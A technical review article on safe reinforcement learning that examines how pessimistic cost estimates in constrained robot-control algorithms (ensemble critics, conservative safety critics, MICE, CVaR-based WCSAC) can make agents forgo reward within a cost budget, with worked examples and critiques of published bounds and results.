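# Excess caution in safe reinforcement learning: pessimistic cost estimates and the reward they give up

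## Cost budgets, cost critics and the meaning of excess caution

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or the learner, finds out by trial and error how to act. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in every state. Training changes the policy to maximize the total reward over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish.

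Safe reinforcement learning tries to limit the harmful errors an agent makes as it learns by trial and error. One simple method is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent collides or falls. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued against relying on this method, because nobody can work out beforehand which penalty matches a given safety requirement. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. They proposed keeping the reward for doing the task separate from a cost for unsafe behaviour, and putting a limit on the cost.

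An agent under a cost limit has to predict its own costs. Many methods raise this prediction as a precaution. Excess caution occurs when they raise it so far that the agent rejects behaviour that would have stayed within the limit and earned more reward.

### The constrained problem

The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process, which goes back to a 1999 book by the mathematician Eitan Altman. The environment returns a reward r and a non-negative cost c at every step. Write J_r(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns in expectation, and J_c(π) for the total cost it incurs in expectation. The problem is then:

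maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

The number d is the budget, and a human chooses it. A policy that meets the limit is feasible.

Safety-Gymnasium is a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. In the version that *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses, an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and the cost budget is 25. In the running tasks, the cost is 1 for each step on which the robot exceeds a speed limit and 0 otherwise. A feasible policy may therefore speed for up to 25 steps per episode, on average.

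Most algorithms multiply a reward or cost that comes k steps later by γ^k before adding it to the total, where γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it lies 15 steps ahead and 0.84 if it lies 17 steps ahead. Discounting keeps very long sums finite, but it can mislead anyone who compares a prediction with a budget, because a cost of 25 spread evenly over 1,000 steps shrinks to about 2.5 when discounted at 0.99 from the first step. Tetteh and Fleming follow the common practice of training on discounted costs and evaluating on undiscounted ones, so a prediction has to be on the same scale as d before anyone can call it too high.

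### Critics and their targets

The agent does not know J_c(π), so it has to learn an estimate. The methods most relevant to this subject use two kinds of neural network for estimation. The reward critic Q_r(s, a) predicts the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The cost critic Q_c(s, a) predicts the discounted cost in the same way. These are called actor-critic methods because a separate network, the actor, represents the policy.

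The cost critic learns from single steps. After a step with cost c that ends in state s′, the algorithm computes the Bellman target

c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the policy picks in s′. It then moves the old prediction part of the way towards the target. Say the step cost 1 and the critic predicts a further 10 from s′ onwards. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, and if the old prediction was 8, it goes up. Half of this is observation and half is guesswork, because the critic's own prediction for s′ sits inside the target. An error there flows back to every state that leads to s′.

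An on-policy method learns only from steps that the current policy has just collected. An off-policy method stores old steps and reuses them, and it may collect new ones with a different policy that explores more than the one it is training. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, point out that off-policy learning makes better use of each sample, which matters when samples come from driving in real traffic, but controls cost less tightly. They apply the budget d to data collection as well as to the finished policy. An on-policy method has only one policy to keep within budget, whereas an off-policy method can exceed the budget while exploring even if the policy it is training stays within it.

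A critic's estimate can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data, and more data would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcomes, which no amount of data removes. After a robot has crossed a ramp once, its critic cannot accurately estimate how often the robot will fall there. After a thousand crossings, the critic may accurately estimate that the robot falls on one crossing in twenty, but it still cannot predict whether the robot will fall on the next.

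Algorithms try to measure epistemic uncertainty by training several critics separately and comparing their predictions for the same state and action. The spread of these predictions is called ensemble disagreement. In Li and colleagues' method, each critic predicts a range of possible cumulative costs, from mild to severe. The width of one critic's range describes the randomness of outcomes, while disagreement between critics at the same point in the range is treated as epistemic uncertainty. This treatment is an assumption, and much of the dispute about excess caution is over whether it holds.

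### The price of cost

To choose actions, the agent has to combine the two predictions. The Lagrangian method does it with a single expression:

Q_r(s, a) − λ(Q_c(s, a) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is never negative, and it sets how much reward one unit of predicted cost must bring in to be worth incurring. Training alternates between two updates. With λ held fixed, the algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that score higher on the expression. With the policy held fixed, it raises λ if predicted cost is above d and lowers λ if predicted cost is below d. If predicted cost stays below d, λ can fall to zero, at which point cost no longer affects the policy update.

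Suppose λ is 2, and one action has 10 more expected reward than another but 4 more expected cost. Its reward minus λ times its cost is then higher by 2, so the agent prefers it. If the critic overstates the extra cost by 2, that difference becomes −2 and the agent rejects the action.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes a high multiplier at the optimum as a sign that the agent is sacrificing a lot of reward to reduce cost. That is right within one task, but the multiplier's size also depends on the units. Tetteh and Fleming fixed λ between 0.06 and 0.15 for navigation tasks, where rewards are in the tens, and between 20 and 30 for running tasks, where they are in the thousands. The higher values for running don't show that those agents were more cautious.

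Some implementations update λ using the cost critic's prediction, as Li and colleagues do in their problem statement, while others use the costs of recently finished episodes. A critic that overestimates costs distorts the choice of actions in both designs, but it directly affects λ only in the first.

### Margin, conservativeness, excess caution

A pessimistic estimate is a cost estimate that a method deliberately raises above the critic's best guess. The margin is the amount by which the pessimistic estimate exceeds the true cost, which can differ from the amount the method added. If the critic's best guess is 4 too low and the method adds 4, the pessimistic estimate is correct and the margin is zero. If the best guess was already correct, adding 4 gives a margin of 4.

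Conservativeness is how far the learner stays below the budget because of its margin, so a gap with another cause doesn't count. Under a budget of 25, a learner may settle on a policy with a true cost of 3 because its cost estimates led it to avoid all the others, or because the most rewarding policy has a cost of 3.

Excess caution is conservativeness that excludes a feasible policy with higher reward. A courier robot that must settle on one of three routes, with a budget of 25, shows how the terms come apart. (The figures are invented.)

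| Route | Reward | True cost | Estimate, margin 4 | Estimate, margin 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canal path | 60 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| Side street | 80 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
| Main road | 95 | 40 | 44 | 48 |

The robot takes the side street both with exact costs and with a margin of 4, so that margin is harmless. With a margin of 8, the side street appears to break the budget, and the robot takes the canal path instead, losing 20 units of reward. The main road is correctly ruled out in every case. If there were also a cycle lane with reward 80 and true cost 12, the margin of 8 would make the robot conservative but not excessively cautious, because it would switch from the side street to the cycle lane without losing any reward.

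As in the example, the test for excess caution is whether replacing the estimated cost with the true cost makes a better policy available within the budget. Everything else stays the same, including the budget, the reward critic, the rule for λ, the exploration method and the length of training.

This test is hard to run because the agent has no access to the true cost, though in a simulator it can be estimated closely. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes, averaged the discounted costs and compared the result with the critic's estimate. Applied to a pessimistic estimate, the same procedure measures the margin, but only for the policy the agent is following. Excess caution concerns policies the agent never adopted, and finding those requires retraining with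 better estimates.

Published comparisons usually fall short of this. On the Ant task, in which a four-legged robot runs under a speed limit, Tetteh and Fleming report a return of 2,656 at an average cost of 0.9 for their method, OQ-SAC, which penalises actions according to the costliest outcomes its critics predict. A standard Lagrangian method reached 2,909 at a cost of 2.9. The budget was 25, so a feasible policy with higher average reward existed. But the two methods differ in how they explore and how they set λ, and the standard deviation of OQ-SAC's return over three training runs (329) was larger than the gap between the methods (253). These figures are therefore not enough to attribute OQ-SAC's lower return to its cost estimate.

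Another of their experiments comes closer to showing excess caution. OQ-SAC's penalty is the average of the four highest of sixteen predicted cost levels. On Hopper, a one-legged runner, they replaced it with the average of all sixteen and kept λ and the other settings the same. Average return went up, and even the costliest tenth of episodes stayed within budget in all three runs. The original penalty may have been too cautious, but return also went up when they kept it and switched off the special exploration instead. With three runs of each, the lighter penalty may or may not have caused the increase.

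### What resembles excess caution

A budget can be too low. Li and colleagues set it at 5 for their speed-limited running tasks, while Tetteh and Fleming allow 25 on similar ones, so a policy that speeds for 15 steps per episode is feasible under the second budget but not the first, even with exact cost estimates. The stricter budget does lose reward, and the remedy is to question the choice of d. A low budget can be hard to distinguish from pessimistic estimates, because adding a margin of 8 to every estimate rules out the same policies as cutting the budget by 8. If designers who would accept a cost of 25 train with a target of 17 because they distrust the critic, they have in effect added a margin of 8, and the test should use a budget of 25.

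Other learners look cautious because they are required to prevent rare disasters. A limit on expected cost can still allow very costly episodes. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, within a budget of 25, yet one episode in ten costs four times the budget. To prevent this, a designer can limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst episodes. For the worst tenth, the CVaR here is 100, so the policy fails. It would fail even if every cost were known exactly, so rejecting it reflects a choice about risk rather than an estimation error. The test for excess caution must therefore compare an estimate with the true value of whichever quantity is limited, the average or the CVaR. The CVaR formula can also be used to raise estimates when the requirement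 concerns the average, and in that case anything it adds beyond the true average is margin.

Low cost can also mean that the agent has not learned the task. On a navigation task called PointGoal1, the same authors found that Constrained Policy Optimization, an older constrained algorithm, kept its average cost at 19, below the budget of 25, with a return of 2.9. Three other algorithms had returns of about 25 at average costs of 47 to 52. The costliest tenth of Constrained Policy Optimization's episodes averaged 139, more than for any of those three, which suggests that the agent was not acting carefully. No algorithm tested there achieved a high return within budget, so the results do not show that one was possible. Still, too heavy a penalty can itself stop an agent from learning, as Ray and colleagues warned, so a failure to learn does not rule out excess caution. Only a second training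 run with accurate costs would show whether excess caution was the cause.

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) uses "conservative exploration" in a separate sense, to describe an agent that must never do much worse than a known baseline policy while it learns. At every point in training, the agent's expected reward so far must be at least (1 − α) times what the baseline would have earned, so α = 0.1 guarantees 90 per cent. When a new policy might break that condition, the agent runs the baseline instead. The condition constrains only reward, and the problem has no separate cost, so there is no cost estimate to correct. An agent could satisfy the condition while colliding with things as often as the baseline does.

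### Cost, violation and unsafe events

The claim that less caution can raise reward without more constraint violations is easy to misread, because "safety" can mean any of three quantities in published results. Average cost is the estimate of J_c(π) from running a policy many times. A violation occurs when the expected cost J_c(π) exceeds the budget d, and its size is J_c(π) − d. An unsafe event is a single collision or fall.

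A learner can incur more cost without exceeding its budget. If its expected cost rises from 5 to 20 under a budget of 25, the violation is zero before and after, so the increase is acceptable under the constrained problem. But if each unit of cost is a collision, the learner now has four times as many collisions on average, which matters to anyone counting them.

Cost also need not track the number of unsafe events. In the navigation tasks of Tetteh and Fleming, the cost of a step is the number of safety conditions the robot is breaking at that moment. A robot that rolls into one hazard and stays there for 30 steps accumulates a cost of 30, while one that clips ten hazards for a step each accumulates 10. Averages also hide how cost is distributed across episodes. Their policy with a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten and a policy with a cost of exactly 20 in every episode both stay within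 the budget. The second has twice the average cost and some unsafe behaviour in every episode, but its cost never exceeds 25 in any of them.

The period over which cost is measured can also change how an agent is judged. Many evaluations measure only the final policy, which may meet the cost budget even if the agent incurred very high costs during training. Ray and colleagues recommended reporting the cost rate, the average cost over the whole of training, alongside the final result, because an agent that learns in the real world causes damage while it is learning.

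## Why learned cost estimates come out too low

A cost critic that is right on average can still underestimate the cost of the actions an agent chooses. An action's estimated cost can be low because its true cost is low or because the critic has underestimated it, so an agent that looks for low cost selects more underestimates than overestimates. *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun and Schwartz, 1993) described the same effect for reward, where the error has the opposite sign and a learner that always takes the highest estimate overestimates the reward it will get.

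### Choosing the action that looks cheapest

Let Q(a) be the true cost of action a. The critic's estimate is Q(a) + ε(a), and the error ε(a) averages zero for every action. Let a* be the action with the lowest true cost. The lowest of all the estimates cannot be higher than the estimate for a*:

min_a [Q(a) + ε(a)] ≤ Q(a*) + ε(a*)

Now average both sides over the errors. The term ε(a*) averages zero and drops out, which leaves

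E[min_a (Q(a) + ε(a))] ≤ min_a Q(a)

The two sides are equal only if a* always has the lowest estimated cost, whatever the errors. Otherwise, the left side is strictly smaller.

Suppose five actions all have a true cost of 8, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. According to a University of Washington table, the lowest of five such errors averages 1.163 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest estimate averages 8 − 2 × 1.163, or about 5.7. An agent that picks the action with the lowest estimate will underestimate its cost by about 2.3 on average. The lowest estimate averages 6.9 with two actions and 4.9 with ten.

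The bias also depends on how close the actions are in value. Thrun and Schwartz found that, with errors spread evenly between −e and e, the bias for n equally good actions is e(n − 1)/(n + 1) before discounting. It falls to zero when the best action is so much better than the others that no error can change which one looks best. They expected a large bias in navigation, where many movements lead to about equally good places, and a small one in games with few good moves. Many safe reinforcement learning benchmarks are navigation tasks.

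The source of the errors matters little. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved a lower bound on the overestimation of reward that does not assume the errors are independent. With the sign reversed for cost, the bound implies that if five actions have the same true cost, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero but have a mean square of 4, the lowest estimate is at least 1 too low. They also produced the bias without any randomness by fitting curves to a few exact values, since the curves were wrong between those points. An agent can therefore underestimate its costs even in a perfectly predictable environment.

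### How the error reaches earlier states

The Bellman target for one state contains the critic's estimate for the next. Suppose an action has an immediate cost of 1 and leads to the state with the five actions above. Its true discounted cost is 1 + 0.99 × 8 = 8.9, but if the target uses the lowest estimate, the target averages 6.6. If the earlier state also offers five such actions, each with an independent error of the same size, the lowest estimate there averages 4.3, less than half the true cost.

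This example is close to a worst case, because all the actions are equally good and the errors are independent. But large errors also occur in practice. In a simulated robot task with a maximum reward of 1, Thrun and Schwartz often saw one type of network learn values that were too high by 10 or more.

The actor-critic methods that dominate safe reinforcement learning don't compute an explicit minimum. They shift the policy towards actions that score well on reward minus λ times cost, so they select for low cost errors only when λ is above zero, and more strongly the larger it is. Gao and colleagues adapt an argument from TD3, an actor-critic algorithm for ordinary rewards, to the case where the agent is over budget and updates its policy to reduce cost. Let π be the policy after a small update based on true costs, and π̂ the policy after the same update based on the critic. Then:

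estimated cost of π̂ ≤ estimated cost of π ≤ true cost of π ≤ true cost of π̂

The outer inequalities hold because each update lowers the quantity it works on. The middle one is an assumption, which fails if the critic overestimates the cost of π. Underestimation is therefore likely in these methods but not guaranteed.

### Why errors in cost do more harm

Adding 5 to a reward critic's estimate for every action doesn't change the agent's choices. Van Hasselt and colleagues made this point about uniform overestimates, and *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with cost. Reward estimates only have to rank the actions correctly, but the learner compares its cost estimate with an absolute number, the budget.

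When a policy's true cost is 28 and the budget is 25, a critic that is 5 too low estimates the cost at 23, which is within budget. If λ depends on the critic, the algorithm lowers λ when it should raise it, and the next policy update gives cost less weight. A uniform error in the critic is as harmless as it is for reward if λ depends on finished episodes, because λ then responds to the true cost of 28.

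Pessimism can keep a policy within budget. If a method raises every estimate to at least the true cost, then any policy that appears to be within budget really is. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, apply pessimistic cost estimates to problems small enough for a table of all states and actions. Their algorithm guarantees that no training episode violates the constraint, even though the agent doesn't know at the start how the environment responds to its actions. An unbiased critic cannot support such a guarantee. If its errors are symmetric, its estimates are too low about half the time, even before the agent starts choosing among them.

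The case for pessimism is even stronger when the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data, because it can't try an action and discover that its cost estimate was too low. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses pessimistic cost estimates in this setting and acknowledges that they narrow the set of policies the learner will accept.

### What Gao and colleagues measured

Gao and colleagues ran their 1,000-episode check on two standard algorithms, Constrained Policy Optimization and PID Lagrangian. PID Lagrangian sets λ according to how far cost exceeds the budget, how much excess has built up and how fast cost is rising. Both algorithms consistently underestimated cost during training across several environments, and Wu and colleagues found the same in an off-policy learner. Gao and colleagues present the gaps as curves and describe them as significant but do not give their size, so it is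 hard to say how large a margin would have closed them.

The measurements are also better evidence that the critic underestimates cost than of why it does. Selection is one possible cause, and the paper's appendix describes another. A critic starts from random values, which are likely to be below the true cost in a high-cost region. Its estimates there would be too low until training corrected them, whatever the policy did. Errors from poor starting values should fade with training, whereas selection can continue for as long as the policy is optimised against the critic.

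### A memory of unsafe states

Gao and colleagues' remedy, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), raises cost estimates near states where the agent has recently incurred a cost. The algorithm stores every positive-cost state that the previous version of the policy visited. It compresses the states with a random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between them, and compares each new state with its ten nearest neighbours in the memory.

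A neighbour at distance l contributes 0.001/(l² + 0.001). An identical state therefore counts as 1 and a state at distance 0.1 as only 0.09. The square root of the sum, after normalisation, is the intrinsic cost c_I, and the Bellman target becomes

c + β c_I + γ Q_c(s′, a′)

The factor β controls the size of the addition. Ideally, the algorithm would compare the critic's estimate with the true optimal value Q* after each update, lowering β if the estimate was too high and raising it if the estimate was too low. The formula for the next β is

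β′ = max{γⁿ(β − α(Q_n − Q*)/c_I), 0}

where α is the step size and Q_n is the estimate after n updates.

The agent doesn't know Q*, so in practice MICE substitutes the discounted cost of episodes sampled with the current policy. This may even be better for checking the budget, because the constraint applies to the cost of the policy in use. But the samples contain little information about actions the policy avoids. For example, the courier robot takes the canal path because a margin of 8 makes the side street look too costly. Its samples show that the canal path costs 10 rather than 18, and β falls. If the same β applies everywhere, the estimate for the side street falls too, and the robot may switch. If β differs between transitions, as in the paper's derivation, the side street keeps its margin, and the robot has no samples to correct it.

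The term γⁿ shrinks β whether or not the estimates are accurate. With γ = 0.99, it equals 0.37 after 100 updates and less than 0.01 after 500. It also shrinks any upward correction, so late in training MICE can hardly correct a critic whose estimates are still too low. Gao and colleagues' proof that their cost estimates converge to the optimal value relies on the added cost fading to zero. It also assumes a finite table and an agent that tries every state and action infinitely often, a setting very different from a neural network learning to avoid hazards.

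### Results on violations and reward

Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four speed-limited running tasks, with a cost budget of 25 and six training runs per method. On the running tasks, they report that MICE had no violations during training and earned more reward than Sauté and Simmer, two methods designed to avoid violations altogether. On the navigation tasks, MICE had fewer violations than the other methods tested and earned similar or higher reward. PID Lagrangian earned more reward than MICE on one running task but exceeded the budget.

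The error in MICE's cost estimates approached zero during training, which supports correcting an underestimate more than keeping a permanent margin. On two navigation tasks, Gao and colleagues tried a simpler correction, which trains two cost critics and uses the higher estimate. This reduced the underestimation, but some remained, which they attribute to the two critics making similar errors. MICE had fewer violations and earned more reward than the two-critic method.

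The paper also tests a constant of 3, 5 or 15 in place of the memory-based intrinsic cost. Reward fell, and violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3, so a larger constant did not reliably make the agent safer. The paper describes the constant both as a replacement for the intrinsic cost and as an addition to the cost value. If a constant of 3 is added to the cost of every step, it accumulates to about 300 over a long episode at a discount of 0.99. If it is added once to the final estimate, it remains 3. In the per-step case, even the smallest constant would far exceed a budget of 25, and the comparison would provide little evidence about the effect of a modest uniform margin.

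### Does overestimation help near danger?

Gao and colleagues argue that overestimating cost discourages exploration, which is useful in high-cost regions and a drawback elsewhere. Their formal argument concerns a critic whose estimate starts too low. Suppose the true cost is 20, the estimate is 5, and each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way to its target. An accurate target of 20 raises the estimate to 6.5, while an inflated target of 25 raises it to 7, which is closer to the true cost. Once the estimate reaches 20, however, the same inflated target pushes it to 20.5. The argument therefore supports inflating the target to correct an underestimate sooner, but gives no reason to raise the estimate above the true cost.

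The argument about exploration covers estimates above the true cost, and it is sound for states that no good feasible policy would visit. In the courier example, raising the main road's estimate from 40 to 48 changes nothing, because the robot should avoid that road anyway. But MICE treats any state with a positive cost as part of a high-cost region. In a running task, the best policy may use its whole cost budget on speeding, and each speeding step adds a state to the memory. Overestimating the cost of these states could steer the agent away from the best feasible policy.

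Gao and colleagues add that overestimates spread less than underestimates, because the policy avoids overestimated actions and their estimates rarely enter a Bellman target. This limits the damage to other states, but the agent also seldom collects the data that would correct the overestimate. The experiment with constants fits their view that raising estimates everywhere is harmful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of raising them only in low-cost regions.

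For tasks with noisy costs, they suggest storing a state only if its expected cumulative cost exceeds a threshold. A suitable threshold could also keep the memory from filling up with states that a good feasible policy needs to visit. But the agent would have to estimate that expected cost, and if its critic underestimates it, the memory could miss the states where the correction matters most.

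## How cost estimates are made pessimistic

Gao and colleagues raise cost estimates near remembered unsafe states. Four common methods are simpler: adding a multiple of the disagreement between several critics, taking the critics' highest prediction, raising predictions during training, and replacing the average cost with the average of the worst outcomes. These methods respond to different kinds of uncertainty or measure it differently, so the amounts they add don't all shrink as the agent collects data.

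### Disagreement between critics

For a given state and action, let Q̄ be the average prediction of several separately trained cost critics and σ the standard deviation of their predictions. A pessimistic estimate is then

Q̄(s, a) + k σ(s, a)

where the designer chooses k. If five critics predict 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22, the average is 20 and σ is 1.4, so k = 2 gives an estimate of 22.8. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use the same expression with a minus sign, which makes an exploring agent optimistic about cost where its critics disagree.

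Taking the highest prediction gives 22 in this example. A common precaution for reward is to take the lowest prediction instead. For example, *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) trains two reward critics and uses the lower prediction. With two critics, the highest prediction equals Q̄ + σ, because each prediction lies one standard deviation from their average. With more critics, it tends to lie further above the average. If the critics' errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of five predictions is on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean. The designer can adjust the pessimism only by changing the number of critics, and a single bad critic can determine the estimate.

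Both methods raise the cost estimate when the critics in the ensemble disagree, which the methods' designers treat as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. If they are right, the added amount shrinks with enough data, because the critics converge, σ approaches zero and the highest prediction approaches the average. But critics can also agree and be wrong, as Gao and colleagues concluded from their test with two critics. If the true cost in the example is 26, the estimates of 22.8 and 22 are both too low.

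### A penalty during training

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a single critic to be pessimistic. They reverse the sign in conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from recorded data that deliberately underestimates reward, so that it overestimates cost instead. The cost is 1 for a catastrophic failure, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. The expected cumulative cost is therefore the probability that an episode ends in failure, and the budget, χ, is the highest acceptable probability of failure.

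The critic Q_C minimises this loss:

w (E_D[Q_C(s, a)] − E_π[Q_C(s, a)]) + ½ E_D[(Q_C(s, a) − target)²]

E_D averages over stored steps, and E_π averages over the same states but with actions drawn from the current policy. The squared term fits the critic to the Bellman target as usual. The term with the minus sign raises predictions for actions that the current policy would take, and the term before it lowers predictions for stored actions. The weight w controls the strength of these two terms.

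For a critic stored as a table, with the target held fixed, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

Q_C(s, a) = target + w (π(a|s)/π_D(a|s) − 1)

where π_D(a|s) is the share of stored visits to s on which the agent took action a. Suppose the agent has gone left and right equally often, but its current policy goes left 90 per cent of the time. With w = 0.05, the penalty raises the estimate for left by 0.04 and lowers the estimate for right by 0.04. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the estimate rises by 0.032. This average is never negative, and it is zero only if the policy matches the stored data.

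The penalty therefore depends on the mismatch between policy and data, which is only a rough guide to epistemic uncertainty. With an even split between left and right, it adds the same amount after a thousand visits as after ten. The added amount fades if the policy settles and its own steps fill the store, but not if the store keeps many steps from older policies. The penalty can also make the critic optimistic about an action that the policy now avoids, because it lowers the estimate for that action below the target, however dangerous the action is.

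### Filtering risky actions

Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the critic in the policy update, where λ weights its predictions, and also as a filter while the agent collects data. The agent samples an action from its policy and executes it only if Q_C(s, a) ≤ ε. Otherwise, it samples again. The threshold is

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − past failure rate)

where the past failure rate is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.1 and a past failure rate of 0.05, the threshold is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. The agent may fail in one episode out of ten, but it may only take actions with a predicted failure probability of at most 1 in 2,000.

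This is strict even if the critic is accurate. If a policy failed in 5 per cent of episodes, and every failure came 250 steps in, discounting would reduce its failure probability at the start of an episode from 0.05 to about 0.004, which is still eight times the threshold. A typical first action would not pass, although the policy fails half as often as the budget allows.

The strictness comes from a step in the proof. For small changes of policy, limiting an action's advantage A_C(s, a), which is how much riskier the action is than the policy's average in that state, would be enough. The filter instead limits the whole risk Q_C(s, a). Since risk is never negative, Q_C is at least as large as the advantage, so any action that passes the filter also meets the limit on the advantage. But in a state where every action carries a 1 per cent risk, the filter rejects every action even though all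 the advantages are zero. This excess caution is separate from the critic's overestimation.

If the past failure rate exceeds χ, the threshold is negative. At a rate of 0.15 it would be −0.0005, and since no probability is below zero, an agent with an accurate critic would reject every action. Training also starts with a threshold of zero, because the algorithm sets the initial past failure rate to χ. To prevent endless sampling, Bharadhwaj and colleagues stop the agent after 100 attempts and have it take the sampled action with the lowest predicted risk. After too many failures, the agent therefore ignores reward when choosing among its samples. It also becomes more likely to pick an action whose risk the critic has underestimated, which works against the penalty.

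The paper's implementation notes can also be read to mean that the agent always draws 100 actions and takes the least risky one that passes. ε would then have no effect on behaviour, because the least risky of the 100 is the same action whether or not it passes.

### The bound on failures

The paper's main guarantee limits the failure probability V_C of each new policy. With high probability,

V_C ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C/(1 − γ)²

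Here ζ is the error from measuring the past failure rate on a limited number of samples, and Δ is the amount by which the critic overestimates the average advantage. The number δ limits how far one update can move the policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The largest magnitude of the new policy's average advantage in any state is ε_C.

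Under this bound, an overestimate of Δ by the critic has the same effect as cutting the budget by Δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 0.0005 cuts a budget of 0.1 to 0.05, and an overestimate of only 0.001 cuts it to zero.

Some overestimation is necessary because the last term works in the other direction. A change of policy also changes which states the agent visits, and the old advantages don't account for that. To guarantee V_C ≤ χ with the largest possible ε_C, which is 2, the paper requires

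Δ > 2√(2δ) γ/(1 − γ) + (1 − γ)ζ

For δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is at least 28. But Q_C is a probability, so advantages lie between −1 and 1, and Δ cannot be more than 2. The condition can hold only if δ is below about 0.00005, so each update can barely change the policy. With larger updates, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy stays within the budget in the worst case, however pessimistic the critic is.

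A further theorem concerns reward. After T updates with step size η, the gap between the optimal reward and the policy's reward is at most

log|A|/(ηT) + 1/((1 − γ)²T) + K Σλ_t/(ηT)

where |A| is the number of actions, λ_t is the multiplier at update t, and K is at most (1 − χ) + 4√(2δ)γ/(1 − γ)². The first two terms would be there without any safety constraint, and they shrink as T grows. The third shrinks only if the sum of the multipliers grows more slowly than T. Bharadhwaj and colleagues argue that the sum stays bounded because λ falls at every update, but a falling λ could level off above zero, and then the third term would never disappear. It could also be very large, since the limit on K is about 5,600 for δ = 0.01.

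They conclude that the constraint slows learning only mildly. However, the theorem is a poor guide to how much reward pessimism gives up. In the appendix's version, a larger Δ makes the bound on lost reward smaller, which would suggest that more overestimation can only help. The proof gets this result by bounding the difference between two quantities by twice their shared upper limit, which is valid only if the subtracted quantity also has a suitable lower limit. They acknowledge in the appendix that a very large Δ would make the algorithm impractical, because no action would pass the filter and the agent would stop acting.

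The last theorem limits total failures during training. If the budget χ shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, the total after T steps grows no faster than √T, so four times as much training at most doubles the limit on failures. The guarantee therefore requires the agent to become more cautious as it gains experience, even if its critic becomes more accurate.

### Experiments in five domains

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks. A point robot and a car each had to cross a maze with traps, where too many steps inside a trap meant failure. A robot arm had to push an upright block without toppling it and, in a separate task, push a block without moving it outside a rectangle. In the fifth task, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling, starting from a controller that could already stand. The budget χ was 0.03, and each method had four training runs.

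The method reduced failure rates by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods, including a learner with no safety constraint, and its reward was similar or better. One likely reason is that failure ended the episode, so a robot that avoided falling had more time to earn reward. Obeying a speed limit has no such benefit, because a robot can usually earn more by breaking it.

The closest competing method also used a safety critic, but based its caution on ensemble disagreement. Its failure rate also came close to zero, but later in training. This favours the training penalty early in training, when the agent has the least data, but each method was run only four times.

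The paper also compares different values of χ. Stricter budgets led to fewer failures and slower growth in reward. Since overestimation acts like a lower χ in the bound, a larger Δ would probably slow learning too, but this experiment varied the budget and not the critic's pessimism. Even with χ = 0, the agent failed quite often at first because the critic was still inaccurate. The failure rate dropped after about 500 episodes.

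These results are now mainly of historical interest. The competing methods date from 2015 to 2017, and later researchers have worried more about the caution itself. McCarthy and colleagues list the method among those that may explore too conservatively, particularly in complex environments.

### The average of the worst outcomes

Yang and colleagues' algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), applies the budget to CVaR, the average cost of the worst share α of outcomes. The critic predicts the mean cost Q_c and the variance V_c, and the method assumes that costs follow a normal distribution. CVaR then has a simple formula, an approach that *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) had already used for reward:

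CVaR_α = Q_c + (φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α) √V_c

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. The factor in front of the standard deviation is about 1.75 for α = 0.1, 0.80 for α = 0.5 and 0.20 for α = 0.9. For α = 1 it is zero, and CVaR is just the average.

The formula resembles Q̄ + kσ, but σ measures how much the critics' estimates of the average cost differ, while √V_c measures how much the cost itself varies. Suppose the robot falls on one ramp crossing in twenty, and each fall has a cost of 1. The average cost of a crossing is then 0.05, and the average cost of the worst tenth of crossings is 0.5, because half of them are falls. A million more crossings would not change either figure. CVaR responds to aleatoric uncertainty, so more data can make the amount it adds to the average cost more accurate but won't necessarily make it smaller.

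The follow-up paper, *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022), attributes the spread of costs to randomness in the policy as well as the environment. An agent can therefore lower its CVaR without lowering its average cost by acting less randomly or taking a steadier route.

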